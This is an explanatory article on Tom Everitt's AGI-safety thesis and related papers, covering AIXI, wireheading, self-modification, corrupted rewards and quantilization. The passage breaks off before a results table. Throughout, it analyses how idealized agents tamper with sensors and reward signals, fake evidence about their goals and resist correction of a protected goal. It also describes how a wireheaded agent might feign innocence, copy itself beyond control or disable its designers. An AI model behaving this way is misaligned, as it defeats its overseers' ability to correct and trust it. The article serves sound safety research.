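# Tom Everitt's "Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence": how idealized agents tamper with their rewards and goals

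## The thesis and the idealized agents it studies

"Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence" is the doctoral thesis of Tom Everitt, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind. He completed it in 2018 at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, whose mathematical theory of ideal agents underlies much of the work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across many cognitive tasks. In his biography, Everitt describes the work as the first PhD thesis devoted to making AGI safe.

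Everitt studied mathematics in Stockholm before turning to the subject. His profile at the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, lists the papers he had co-authored by 2016, on tampering with rewards, self-modification, decision theory and the "death" of artificial agents. He published the models and theorems of his doctoral years as separate papers between 2015 and 2018, most of them with Hutter. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) sums up the ANU group's agenda under four headings: corruption of rewards and data, corrigibility (whether an agent lets people correct it), self-modification, and decision theory.

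Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, ask a question that runs through this work: "How can we design good goals for arbitrarily intelligent agents?" The word "arbitrarily" matters because a crude goal that is harmless in a program too weak to do anything but the intended task may fail once the program finds other ways to satisfy it. Guarding the agent from outside is a poor answer because it pits the designers' ingenuity against the agent's, and a self-improving agent may win. Everitt and Hutter instead look for goals and designs that give the agent no motive to cheat, so that safety does not depend on the agent staying weak.

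### Histories, beliefs and value

A chapter on universal artificial intelligence by Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, gives the most accessible account of the common framework. An agent takes an action a₁, the environment returns a percept e₁, and the two continue to alternate. Each percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image or a chess position, and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. An action can affect any later percept, however distant.

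The agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a belief, meaning a probability distribution over candidate environments, and it revises that belief by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive. Its goal is to maximize a discounted sum of rewards,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35% of an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum finite (it can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) when each reward is at most 1), and it gives the agent a reason to act sooner rather than later. The value of a policy is the expected size of this sum if the agent follows that policy. When the true environment is unknown, the agent computes the expectation under its own belief.

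Most research on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to maximize reward, starts from a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent can see which state it is in, so its policy only needs to map states to actions. If there are finitely many states, the agent can learn by visiting each one many times.

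A history-based agent has none of these conveniences. The chapter's example is a shopper in a supermarket who has to remember what is in the fridge at home, because nothing on the shelves reveals it. The difference matters because Everitt's results do not all concern the same kind of agent. His 2017 work on corrupted rewards, with Victoria Krakovna and others, uses ordinary MDPs and adds only the possibility that the reward the agent observes is wrong.

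### AIXI

Hutter's agent AIXI is the extreme case of the history-based framework. Its design combines Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the data with Occam's razor, which favors the simplest.

AIXI's hypotheses are all the computable environments, meaning those whose percept probabilities some computer program can calculate. Each environment ν gets the prior weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it in some fixed programming language. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits starts with about one in a million. An environment that only echoes the agent's actions has a very short program, so it gets a higher weight than one with several players inside an intricate physics simulation,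 which requires a long program.

AIXI then averages the predictions of all these environments into a single mixture:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(percepts | actions), summed over all computable ν.

The chapter in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* writes the mixture slightly differently, as a sum over programs p, each with weight 2^(−length of p), keeping only the programs whose output matches the percepts so far. The two forms are closely related because the shortest program for an environment contributes exactly 2^(−K). The agent learns by conditioning on each new percept, which removes the programs that predicted something else and divides the weight among the rest.

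To choose its actions, AIXI evaluates every policy by its expected discounted reward under the mixture and follows the best one. In effect, it searches a tree of possible futures, averaging over the environment's possible responses and maximizing over its own actions. "Universal agent" is the general name for AIXI and its close variants.

A convergence theorem shows that, in any computable environment, the mixture's predictions approach the true probabilities, with probability 1, along the sequence of actions the agent actually takes. The guarantee doesn't extend to actions the agent never takes. An agent that never tries the new restaurant in town will learn to predict its usual restaurants perfectly but may stay wrong about the new one forever. Because AIXI explores too little, it may never find the best available policy. Its choices also depend on the programming language that defines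 K. For any given decision, changing only that language can make AIXI favor any of the options. AIXI is optimal only relative to its own prior.

AIXI is also impossible to build because it is uncomputable, which Hutter names as the model's major drawback in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. Researchers have built approximations, including MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the space of all programs with a limited family of prediction trees and exhaustive planning with random sampling. On a desktop computer, it learned tic-tac-toe, a small version of poker, and Pac-Man with the screen compressed to 16 bits, all without being told the rules. The theory is still under development, and Google DeepMind (2024) presented a textbook on it that gives algorithms for approximating AIXI.

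### Why a perfect reward maximizer would wirehead

Everitt and Hutter's running example is a chess agent that receives reward 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will notice that it can modify its sensors to always report a win. Getting high reward by interfering with the reward signal or the sensors, instead of doing the task, is called wireheading. The name comes from a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner ran a wire into the pleasure center of rats' brains and gave the rats a button to activate it, which they pressed incessantly.

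The formula for a reward agent shows where the motive comes from. In the one-step version, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r,

where B(s | a) is the agent's probability of reaching state s, B(r | s) is its probability of observing reward r in that state, and the sum runs over all states and rewards. The state includes the sensors as well as the board. Suppose the agent expects to win seven games in ten by honest play. Honest play is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while a sensor fixed at 1 is worth 1. The agent need not even be sure of success. If a failed attempt costs it the game, tampering is still the better choice whenever its chance of working exceeds 70%.

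If rewards are capped at 1, the most any policy can be worth to AIXI is 1/(1 − γ), the value of receiving a reward of 1 at every step. A perfect planner that is confident it can secure those rewards by tampering has nothing further to gain from the task. AIXI may not have this confidence, because the convergence theorem does not guarantee that it will form correct beliefs about a tampering action it has never tried. The argument therefore shows that AIXI has a motive to tamper, but whether it does so depends on what it believes and what it is able to tamper with.

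*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, presents the problem in a small gridworld, where the agent moves between tiles. One tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest safe integer in JavaScript, about 10^16, which is far more than any reward available under the ordinary rules.

A wireheaded agent no longer has a direct interest in pleasing anyone, but it might still act to protect its reward stream. In their 2018 chapter, Everitt and Hutter suggest that it might behave innocently so that nobody shuts it down, copy itself out of its designers' control, or, at worst, threaten or disable them.

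Bill Hibbard proposed a different kind of agent in 2012, one with a utility function u that scores states of the world. Its value formula is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s).

The utility agent's objective does not include the reward signal. If the agent tampers with its sensor and the game is still lost, tampering is worth −1 to it, whatever the sensor reports. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference between the two designs with Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a device that offers perfect, pleasant delusions. They conclude that a reward agent would plug into the machine, while a utility agent would decline.

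Somebody has to write u. This is easy for chess, but nobody knows how to state the function precisely for a goal such as making humans happy. A second, technical problem is that the agent itself evaluates u, so u has to take the agent's internal representation of the world as its input. In a neural network, the designers may be unable to read that representation, let alone define a goal in terms of it. A reward agent has neither problem, since its designers only need to give reward in proportion to how satisfied they are.

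Giving an agent a utility function does not by itself protect against reward tampering. A utility function over histories can be the sum of observed rewards, which makes the agent a reward maximizer. The protection comes from defining utility over states of the world instead of evidence about them. Value learning tries to get this protection without a hand-written utility function. The agent treats the true utility function as unknown and infers it from evidence. Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning is one version of this approach.

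### The case for studying ideal agents

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) give two reasons for proving theorems about an agent that nobody can build. First, Bayesian agents come with a powerful and consistent theory of learning and reasoning. Second, any intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to the Bayesian ideal, because better beliefs and better planning serve almost any goal. Everitt and Hutter therefore expect agents to converge toward Bayesian reasoning as they become more intelligent.

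They also draw a loose connection to neural networks. A network's many effectively different parameter settings resemble a class of hypotheses, and its tendency to favor some of them over others resembles a prior. But a network does not update perfectly in the Bayesian sense on new data, so they warn against concluding too much about practical systems from theorems about Bayesian ones.

The warning deserves at least as much weight as the argument. We can infer from an incentive to reason better which way a system will change, but not how fast, and the system may be dangerous or useful long before it is close to the ideal. The argument also assumes an agent that already has a goal and plans how to achieve it, and whether a given trained system fits that description is an empirical question.

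A 2016 result by Everitt, Jarryd Martin and Hutter on death in universal agents shows both the appeal and the hazards of the method. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. If two percepts are possible and each gets 0.4, the missing 0.2 can be read as the agent's probability that its experience will end. The formalism gives that event a reward of 0. An agent with rewards between 0 and 1 will therefore try to survive, and one with rewards between −1 and 0 will seek its own termination. This is surprising because shifting all rewards by a constant usually doesn't change behavior. The result suggests a safety device, a powerful agent that shuts itself down, though such an agent would have no incentive to limit collateral damage. The conclusion also depends on a convention about what the missing probability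 means, which a practical system need not share.

### The AGI Safety Literature Review

The review sets this research program alongside related work. Everitt and colleagues published it in the survey track of the 2018 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, as an accessible collection of references for a young field. It covers how to think about AGI, when it might arrive, what could go wrong, how to design AGI to prevent those problems, and public policy.

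To list the problems, Everitt and colleagues compared nine research agendas, among them those of DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and found seven recurring clusters:

- value specification: getting the system to work toward the right goals
- reliability: making sure it keeps those goals
- corrigibility: having it cooperate when people try to fix mistakes in its design
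- security against adversaries
- safe learning, without fatal mistakes along the way
- intelligibility: understanding its decisions
- societal consequences, from law to military power

Other problems have been studied less. For instance, an agent might create subagents that keep running after it is shut down. A robot is also part of the world it acts on, whereas the standard theory assumes that agent and environment are clearly separate. This assumption is a weakness of AIXI too.

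The design ideas are grouped under mostly the same headings. Value specification gets by far the most space, and its ideas include learning a reward function from human behavior or from people's ratings of short video clips. Under corrigibility, the review describes three ways to stop an agent from resisting shutdown: adjust its rewards so that it is indifferent, make it act as though shutdown will never happen, or leave it uncertain about its goal so that it treats a shutdown command as information about that goal. A final category covers other ideas, such as confining a system to answering questions.

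The review cites several surveys on when AGI might arrive. A poll of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference gave a median date of 2045 for superhuman AGI. A larger survey of 550 people gave medians between 2040 and 2050 for human-level AGI, and a survey of 352 machine learning researchers gave a median of 2061 for when AI would outperform workers at all tasks. Everitt and colleagues found little consensus, but they considered AGI within a few decades, followed by a rapid move past human intelligence, "a distinct possibility." They wrote that one could say public policy on AGI did not exist. They also described growing talk of an arms race between states and cited Seth Baum's argument that regulation may backfire by making researchers look for ways around it, and that measures that make researchers want to build safe systems would work better.

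Seven years later, Everitt was a core contributor to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out to develop their own approach to the risks of AGI, whereas the 2018 review had collected other people's proposals. The 2025 paper's thirty authors all worked on it at Google DeepMind. They include Krakovna and Shane Legg, whose definition of intelligence with Hutter opens the technical part of the review. The 2018 review covered a wide range of technical problems, but it didn't prioritize them in a plan that a developer could follow, and it said little about deliberate misuse, mostly in its policy pages. It also had no section on language models. In 2018, Everitt and colleagues considered reinforcement learning "currently the most promising framework for developing intelligent agents and AGI," and they gave about a paragraph to learning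 from human ratings, which later became a standard part of training chatbots.

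## Removing the motive to tamper with evidence or goals

In 2016 Everitt published two companion papers on ways a capable agent might escape its designers' control. One, with Hutter, is about agents that distort the evidence they receive. The other, with Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter, is about agents that rewrite themselves.

### Treating reward as evidence

With value reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter try to combine the reward agent's ease of control with the utility agent's resistance to wireheading. The agent still receives a reward, but treats it as evidence about the true utility function.

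In the model, a principal (a chess judge, say) looks at the state s and emits an inner reward equal to u\*(s), where u\* is the true utility function. Instead of the inner reward, the agent sees an observed reward r, which is the result of applying a delusion function d to the inner reward. If the sensors work, d returns the inner reward unchanged. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, d always returns 1. The delusion function is part of the state because sensors are part of the world.

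The agent holds two sets of beliefs. The first, B, consists of the probabilities B(s | a) and B(r | s) from the reward agent's formula. The second, C, starts from a prior C(u) over candidate utility functions. Each candidate predicts one exact reward in each state, so C(r | s) is the combined prior weight of the candidates for which u(s) = r. When a reward arrives, the agent discards every candidate that predicted something else and rescales the rest, which gives the posterior C(u | s, r). The value of an action is then

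V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s), summed over s, r and u.

An unconstrained value learner wireheads just as a reward agent does, even though the last factor in its formula scores the state instead of the reward. Observing r rules out every candidate utility function except those with u(s) = r. The average of u(s) over the remaining candidates is therefore r, and the formula reduces to the reward agent's.

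Everitt and Hutter use a small chess example to show how an agent can gain by tampering with evidence about its goal. The game can end in a neutral state or in a loss for the agent. The true utility function, u₁, gives 0 to the neutral state and −1 to a loss, while a rival, u₂, gives 0 and +1. The agent starts with a sensible prior, C(u₁) = 2/3 and C(u₂) = 1/3. If it loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it becomes certain of u₂, because only u₂ gives a reward of 1 for a loss. It then values the lost game at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral state. The agent therefore chooses to lose, since this creates false evidence for a goal that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter point out that agents that infer goals from human choices or advice have the same incentive.

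Their remedy relies on a mismatch between the two beliefs. In the lost game with the faked sensor, B puts probability 1 on observing a reward of 1, whereas C gives that reward a probability of only 1/3. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that it thinks the action could lead to. The designers do not have to list the actions that count as tampering, and they do not have to find the sensors in the agent's internal representation of the world. They only need to be able to query its probabilities.

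The no-wireheading theorem follows in two lines. For a permitted action, C(r | s) can stand in for B(r | s), and it cancels against the denominator in Bayes' rule:

Summing over r, Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σ C(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u).

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over s and u.

According to the first line, the agent cannot expect its own action to shift its opinion about the goal in any particular direction, a principle Stuart Armstrong earlier proposed as conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn from observations, just as looking in the fridge should change your estimate of whether there is milk inside, although deciding to open it should not. The second line no longer contains the observed reward. Losing without tampering is now worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so the constrained agent prefers the neutral state at 0.

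The condition does not rule out every delusion. Everitt and Hutter say the example also permits a sensor stuck at 0 and a sensor that swaps 1 and −1. By their definition, these pass only in the neutral state, where the reward would have been 0 anyway. In a lost game, the stuck sensor fails because neither candidate function predicts a 0, and the swapping sensor fails because it makes a reward of 1 twice as likely as C allows. If each candidate function had a prior of one half, the swapping sensor would pass even in a lost game, because both rewards would be equally likely before and after the swap.

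### A toy test, and the limits of a single step

To check the theorem, Everitt and Hutter built a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions: accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at +3. The model had seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. The agents could go directly to any state. The reward agent always chose one with the sensor stuck at +3. The constrained agent first worked out its prior C from B, using two states where the experimenters guaranteed that the sensor was accurate, and then chose among the permitted actions. Under most settings, only actions that left the sensor accurate were permitted.

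This is more a worked example than a test of whether the method scales. In practice, the hardest part is choosing a C that agrees with B wherever the sensors work. With finite lists of rewards and utility functions, a few trusted states give a system of linear equations for C. Everitt and Hutter left open what happens when no prior fits exactly. The condition is also strict, since it applies to every state with nonzero probability. An agent with beliefs as broad as AIXI's would assign some probability to a corrupted sensor after almost any action, so the condition might rule out every action. The theorem assumes that at least one action is allowed.

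Even when the theorem applies, it removes only the agent's motive to tamper. The agent may still delude itself by accident, or someone else may tamper with it. The candidate utility functions could also include one that rewards the sensor reading itself. This function agrees with every observation, faked or not, so evidence can never rule it out. Everitt and Hutter hoped that its prior weight would be too small to matter.

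The theorem also covers just one action and one reward. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that keep learning a reward function while they maximize it. They call a learning process unriggable if the agent's behavior cannot push the expected result in any direction. This condition is close to the 2016 one, but it is too weak to prevent tampering. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess agent plays white or black and gives it the goal of winning for that side. Before the flip, the agent can choose to reverse the goal, so that it will play one side but be rewarded if the other wins. Each goal still has probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

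Riggable processes are worse. In a small gridworld, the agent could ask a parent whether to become a banker, a goal worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1. The agent knew that either parent would answer "doctor," but until it asked, it treated the two goals as equally likely. It therefore went straight for the money without asking. It valued this plan at 4.9, but by the correct goal, doctor, it earned −0.1.

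Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend a stronger property, uninfluenceability, which means that the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. For example, the goal could be whatever a person would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a note of its own, but it would learn nothing from that note about what the person would have written.

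### Three ways to value a changed self

An agent with accurate sensors might still change its own goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) gives the example of a chess program that plays through a text interface with a bug. The program can submit a command instead of a move, and so replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

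The model of self-modification splits each action into two parts, the first of which acts on the world. In policy modification, the second part selects the policy the agent will follow from the next step on. In utility modification, it selects the next utility function, which changes the agent's later choices. The agent can make any such change at any time. This deliberately exaggerates what real systems can do, because if an agent with unlimited freedom to modify itself has no reason to misuse it, neither does an agent with less freedom.

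How an agent treats the option to modify itself depends on how it computes value. Every version adds the utility of the current step to the discounted value of what follows, but the versions differ in which utility function they use and which policy they assume will choose later actions. A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that the modified policy will choose the later actions.

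A made-up example, not from the paper, shows the difference. In it, the discount factor is 0.9 and honest play earns 0.5 per step. The agent can either keep its goal or change it to "always 1" while making one more honest move. If it changes its goal, it earns nothing from then on, as measured by its original goal.

| Agent | Utility function used | Later actions expected from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching |
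|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present or future policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Present | Future policy | 5 | 0.5 |

Keeping the goal is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 to all three agents. The hedonistic agent values switching at 10 because it scores every step from the switch onward at 1, including the switching step itself. The ignorant agent values switching at 5, the same as keeping the goal, because it expects to go on playing as before. The realistic agent values switching at only 0.5, which comes from its last honest move, and counts nothing after that. This assumes that the agent stops playing well after the switch, an assumption added to the paper's definitions. An agent with the goal "always 1" is indifferent between moves, so it might keep playing well but would have no reason to.

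Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each type of agent. Theorem 14 shows that, in any environment, an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent is to always switch to a utility function that always returns 1. The worst outcome they describe is a "survival agent", which cares only about staying on, like a wireheaded agent guarding its reward stream. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the prospect of tampering with its rewards later can give an agent a motive to stay on even before it tampers. Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, which is dangerous because it may wreck itself by accident.

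Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would do worse after some possible percept. It could instead take the same action in the world and keep its original policy. Its beliefs and utilities do not depend on the modification itself, so this alternative is equally good after every other percept and strictly better after that one. An optimal agent would therefore not have picked the worse successor, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The theorem is stronger than Hibbard's earlier result that some optimal policy does not modify itself, because it covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

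The guarantee applies only along the course of action the agent actually takes. It also requires that the realistic agent both judge the future by its present goal and predict what its successor will do. The ignorant agent does only the first, so it isn't safe. The theorem also doesn't rule out wireheading. A realistic agent whose utility is its observed reward would refuse to rewrite that utility function but might still hack the chess program to report wins.

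### A protected goal resists correction

In the constructed case, the realistic agent was right to reject the new goal because it was worthless. But the agent would also resist if the designers tried to replace a mistaken utility function with a better one, because it would judge its corrected successor by the old function, and the successor would score badly. The realistic value formula doesn't represent the possibility that the old goal is wrong.

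Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it also affects learning. A realistic agent that learns its goal by replacing its utility function as evidence comes in has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove its own exploration, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

Value reinforcement learning avoids the first problem by using the same value formula throughout. The agent expects to judge outcomes by its future, better-informed beliefs about the true utility function, so learning doesn't change what it is trying to do. Everitt and Hutter rejected a simpler agent that maximizes utility according to its current estimate, because it would try to stop that estimate from changing. They left as open questions whether their own design accepts correction and whether it survives self-modification.

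The later many-step analysis suggests that the conflict is fundamental. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To remove the agent's motive to interfere, the designers would have to settle the learning rules in advance, when they are least likely to know about any mistakes in them.

More recent work looks for goals that lead an agent to accept updates. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a goal as recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and every agent it gives a reason to create also has a recursively corrigible goal. Without the second requirement, an agent could accept correction but hand its work to a successor that does not. The paper also defines the opposite danger, an incentive for an agent to tamper with its own goal. The test for this incentive caps the value of ending up with a changed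 goal at the value of keeping the present one, and checks whether the best actions change. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies the 2016 results to people who can override an agent. If their power to enforce the agent's goal obstructs the agent, it has an instrumental reason to change how that power works.

### Agents that are almost rational

Theorem 16 concerns a perfect maximizer. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that a nearly perfect maximizer does not get a similar guarantee if its imperfection lies in how it chooses actions.

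Their central case is the ε-optimizer, whose expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best achievable. If the agent can modify itself, its expected shortfall at step t, measured from that step onward, can be as large as

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

The reason is that a loss at step t is discounted to γ^(t−1) of its size when the agent makes its first choice, so a tolerance of ε at the start allows a much bigger loss later. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss grows tenfold in about 22 steps, and after about 66 it reaches 10, everything the agent could have earned. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound. It switches to a new policy at each step, and all the policies behave perfectly until a certain step, after which they do nothing useful. At the first step, the later failure is discounted enough to fall within the tolerance.

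Unlike a fixed policy that stays within ε of the best in every situation, the self-modifying agent can decay in this way, because a good first choice does not guarantee good successors.

Tětek and colleagues also consider errors of knowledge, where a perfect maximizer has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or too steep a discount. The resulting losses can be large, but they do not grow over time, and self-modification does not raise the worst case. Such an agent keeps choosing well given its slightly mistaken goals or beliefs, and has no reason to make itself worse. A utility function that is off by at most ε per step causes a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers.

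These are worst-case bounds, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decay this fast. Their model also leaves out human correction, which might catch the decline. The result still weakens the case for reasoning from ideal agents to real ones, because even if agents approach the Bayesian ideal as they become more capable, one that comes very close may still lack the ideal agent's guarantee.

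How the agent evaluates a change matters too. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) analyzes a system that edits itself only when it can prove that the edit raises its immediate utility. Such edits can make the system so flexible that the statistical conditions for reliable learning no longer hold. Theorem 16 does not cover this system because it applies to realistic agents, which judge an edit by its effect on the whole future.

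### Self-modification in trained agents

The 2016 theorems assume that the agent knows what each modification will do. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which Everitt co-wrote, tested agents that had to learn this from experience. In its "whisky and gold" world, reaching the gold earns 50 points and each step costs 1. A flask of whisky on the way earns 5, but drinking it makes the agent act at random 90% of the time, so the agent takes much longer to reach the gold.

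Leike and colleagues trained two versions of Rainbow, a deep reinforcement learning system. The standard version learns off-policy, so it estimates how well it could do if it followed the best policy from then on. It drank the whisky, because the best plan for a drunk agent is still to walk straight to the gold. The other version used Sarsa, an on-policy rule that estimates how well the agent will do given how it actually behaves, including its random moves. It learned to walk around the flask. The contrast resembles the one between ignorant and realistic agents, although here the whisky changes the agent's behavior but not its goal.

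In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) repeated the test with two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The instructions described the whisky only as an item worth 5 points. Agents with a fixed prompt kept taking it, with a median true score of −4. Agents that reviewed their results and rewrote their instructions avoided it after one round of three episodes and scored 44. The fixed-prompt agents carried no memory between attempts, so their failure shows only that they didn't guess the danger in advance. The whisky also lowers the agent's reward, so any agent that learns from reward has a reason to avoid it. Neither experiment tests the hedonistic case, in which a change to the agent raises its measured score.

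*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes a newer experiment that comes closer to letting agents edit their goals. Claude Opus 5 worked on improving a program over 15 sessions, guided by a short statement of values such as openness to change. In the main runs, the software restored the statement before every session, so the agent could not alter it. Statements favoring openness raised scores across six tasks, and statements favoring caution lowered them. When the agent was allowed to revise its own values, the gap narrowed, as the best-performing values did worse and the worst-performing ones did better. The values were advice on how to pursue a fixed score, so this result is not evidence for or against Theorem 16. But it is a practical reason not to assume that an agent free to rewrite its guidance will keep the parts that work.

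## Learning when the reward signal may be wrong

The designs in the previous section remove an agent's motive to distort its evidence, but a faulty sensor can mislead an agent that has no such motive. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* what an agent can learn when its rewards may be wrong for any reason. In one of their examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for a high score while losing every race. In another, a household robot learns that water from the shower shorts out its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. Everitt and colleagues treat these cases and deliberate wireheading as one problem, reward corruption, in which the reward the agent observes differs from the true reward.

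### Corrupt-reward decision processes

Their model is an ordinary Markov decision process with one addition. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. A corruption function C turns it into the reward the agent does see:

observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s)).

The corruption function C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in states where the sensors work. The agent doesn't know C or the true rewards.

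Everitt and colleagues score an agent by its regret, which is the true reward it loses by not knowing its environment. If G(π) is the expected total of true rewards over t steps under policy π, then

regret(π) = max G(π′) − G(π), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

The worst-case regret of a policy is its largest regret in any environment the agent might be facing.

Ordinary reinforcement learning copes with noisy rewards because errors that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low average out over many visits. Corruption is harder to handle because it is systematic. The robot can return to the shower a thousand times and read 1 every time. An agent that searches for high readings also tends to find the places where corruption makes them too high.

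Without further assumptions the problem has no good solution. The no-free-lunch theorem supposes that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and that the agent cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Then, for every policy, starting state and number of steps,

worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst possible policy.

To see why, suppose the robot can be in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or in the kitchen, where it observes 0. In one world the sensor is accurate, so the shower is worth 1 and the kitchen 0. In the other, the sensor reverses every reward, so the shower is worth 0 and the kitchen 1. The robot's observations are the same in both worlds, so any policy behaves the same way in both. A robot that spends 100 steps in the shower has a regret of 0 in the first world and 100 in the second. One that splits those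 steps equally between the two rooms has a regret of 50 in each world, and no policy can improve on that worst case. The general proof pairs every environment with one that produces the same observations but has the true rewards reversed.

Everitt and colleagues' summary of the theorem, that no agent can outperform a random one, is slightly too strong. If nine of ten available actions lead to the shower, a robot that acts at random spends 90% of its time there, so it does worse in its worst case than the robot that divides its time equally.

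### Limits on corruption are not enough

Everitt and colleagues assume a limit on how many states can have corrupt rewards. The designers guarantee that some states are safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the lab, and at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They don't assume that observed rewards are never far from true ones, because all the motivating examples violate that assumption. The boat, for example, had a high score but a true reward of zero.

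They then make the task easier still by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it can stay wherever it likes, and that high rewards are common (for instance, at least half the risky states have a true reward of at least ½). Even so, they construct environments in which two kinds of Bayesian agent do almost as badly as possible. One maximizes observed reward, while the other maximizes expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. With n risky states, both can have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.9 if there are ten such states.

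The second agent's failure is more surprising. After visiting every state, it settles on the one it believes is best. But its observations also fit a world in which that state is corrupt and truly the worst, while the state that looks worst is truly the best. The assumptions allow such a world because only two of its states are corrupt.

This result limits what we can expect from value reinforcement learning, which also treats reward as evidence. An agent with no incentive to deceive itself may still be unable to tell which reward readings to trust. However, the result concerns the worst case. By definition, the second agent does as well as possible on average under its own beliefs, so it may do well in most environments if those beliefs are sensible and corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues care about the worst case because an optimizing agent seeks out the corrupt states.

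### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilization, an idea from Jessica Taylor, limits how hard the agent optimizes its observed reward. The agent explores every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, the agent will probably pick a good one.

The bound follows from counting. Let N be the number of states. Under the easy assumptions, at least (1 − δ)N states make the list. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ each, so the expected true reward per step is at least

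δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which gives

long-run regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

With 1,000 states and one corrupt state, the threshold is about 0.97 and the list has at least 32 states. The regret is at most about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the two Bayesian agents. Other kinds of randomness don't give this protection. If almost every action leads to the corrupt state, an agent that usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally picks one at random will end up there with either kind of choice.

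Everitt and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with 25 states, one of them a corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles worth 0.1. They compared quantilizers with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, and with a "softmax" version that favors actions with higher estimates but doesn't always choose the highest. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps per run. The table gives the average true reward.

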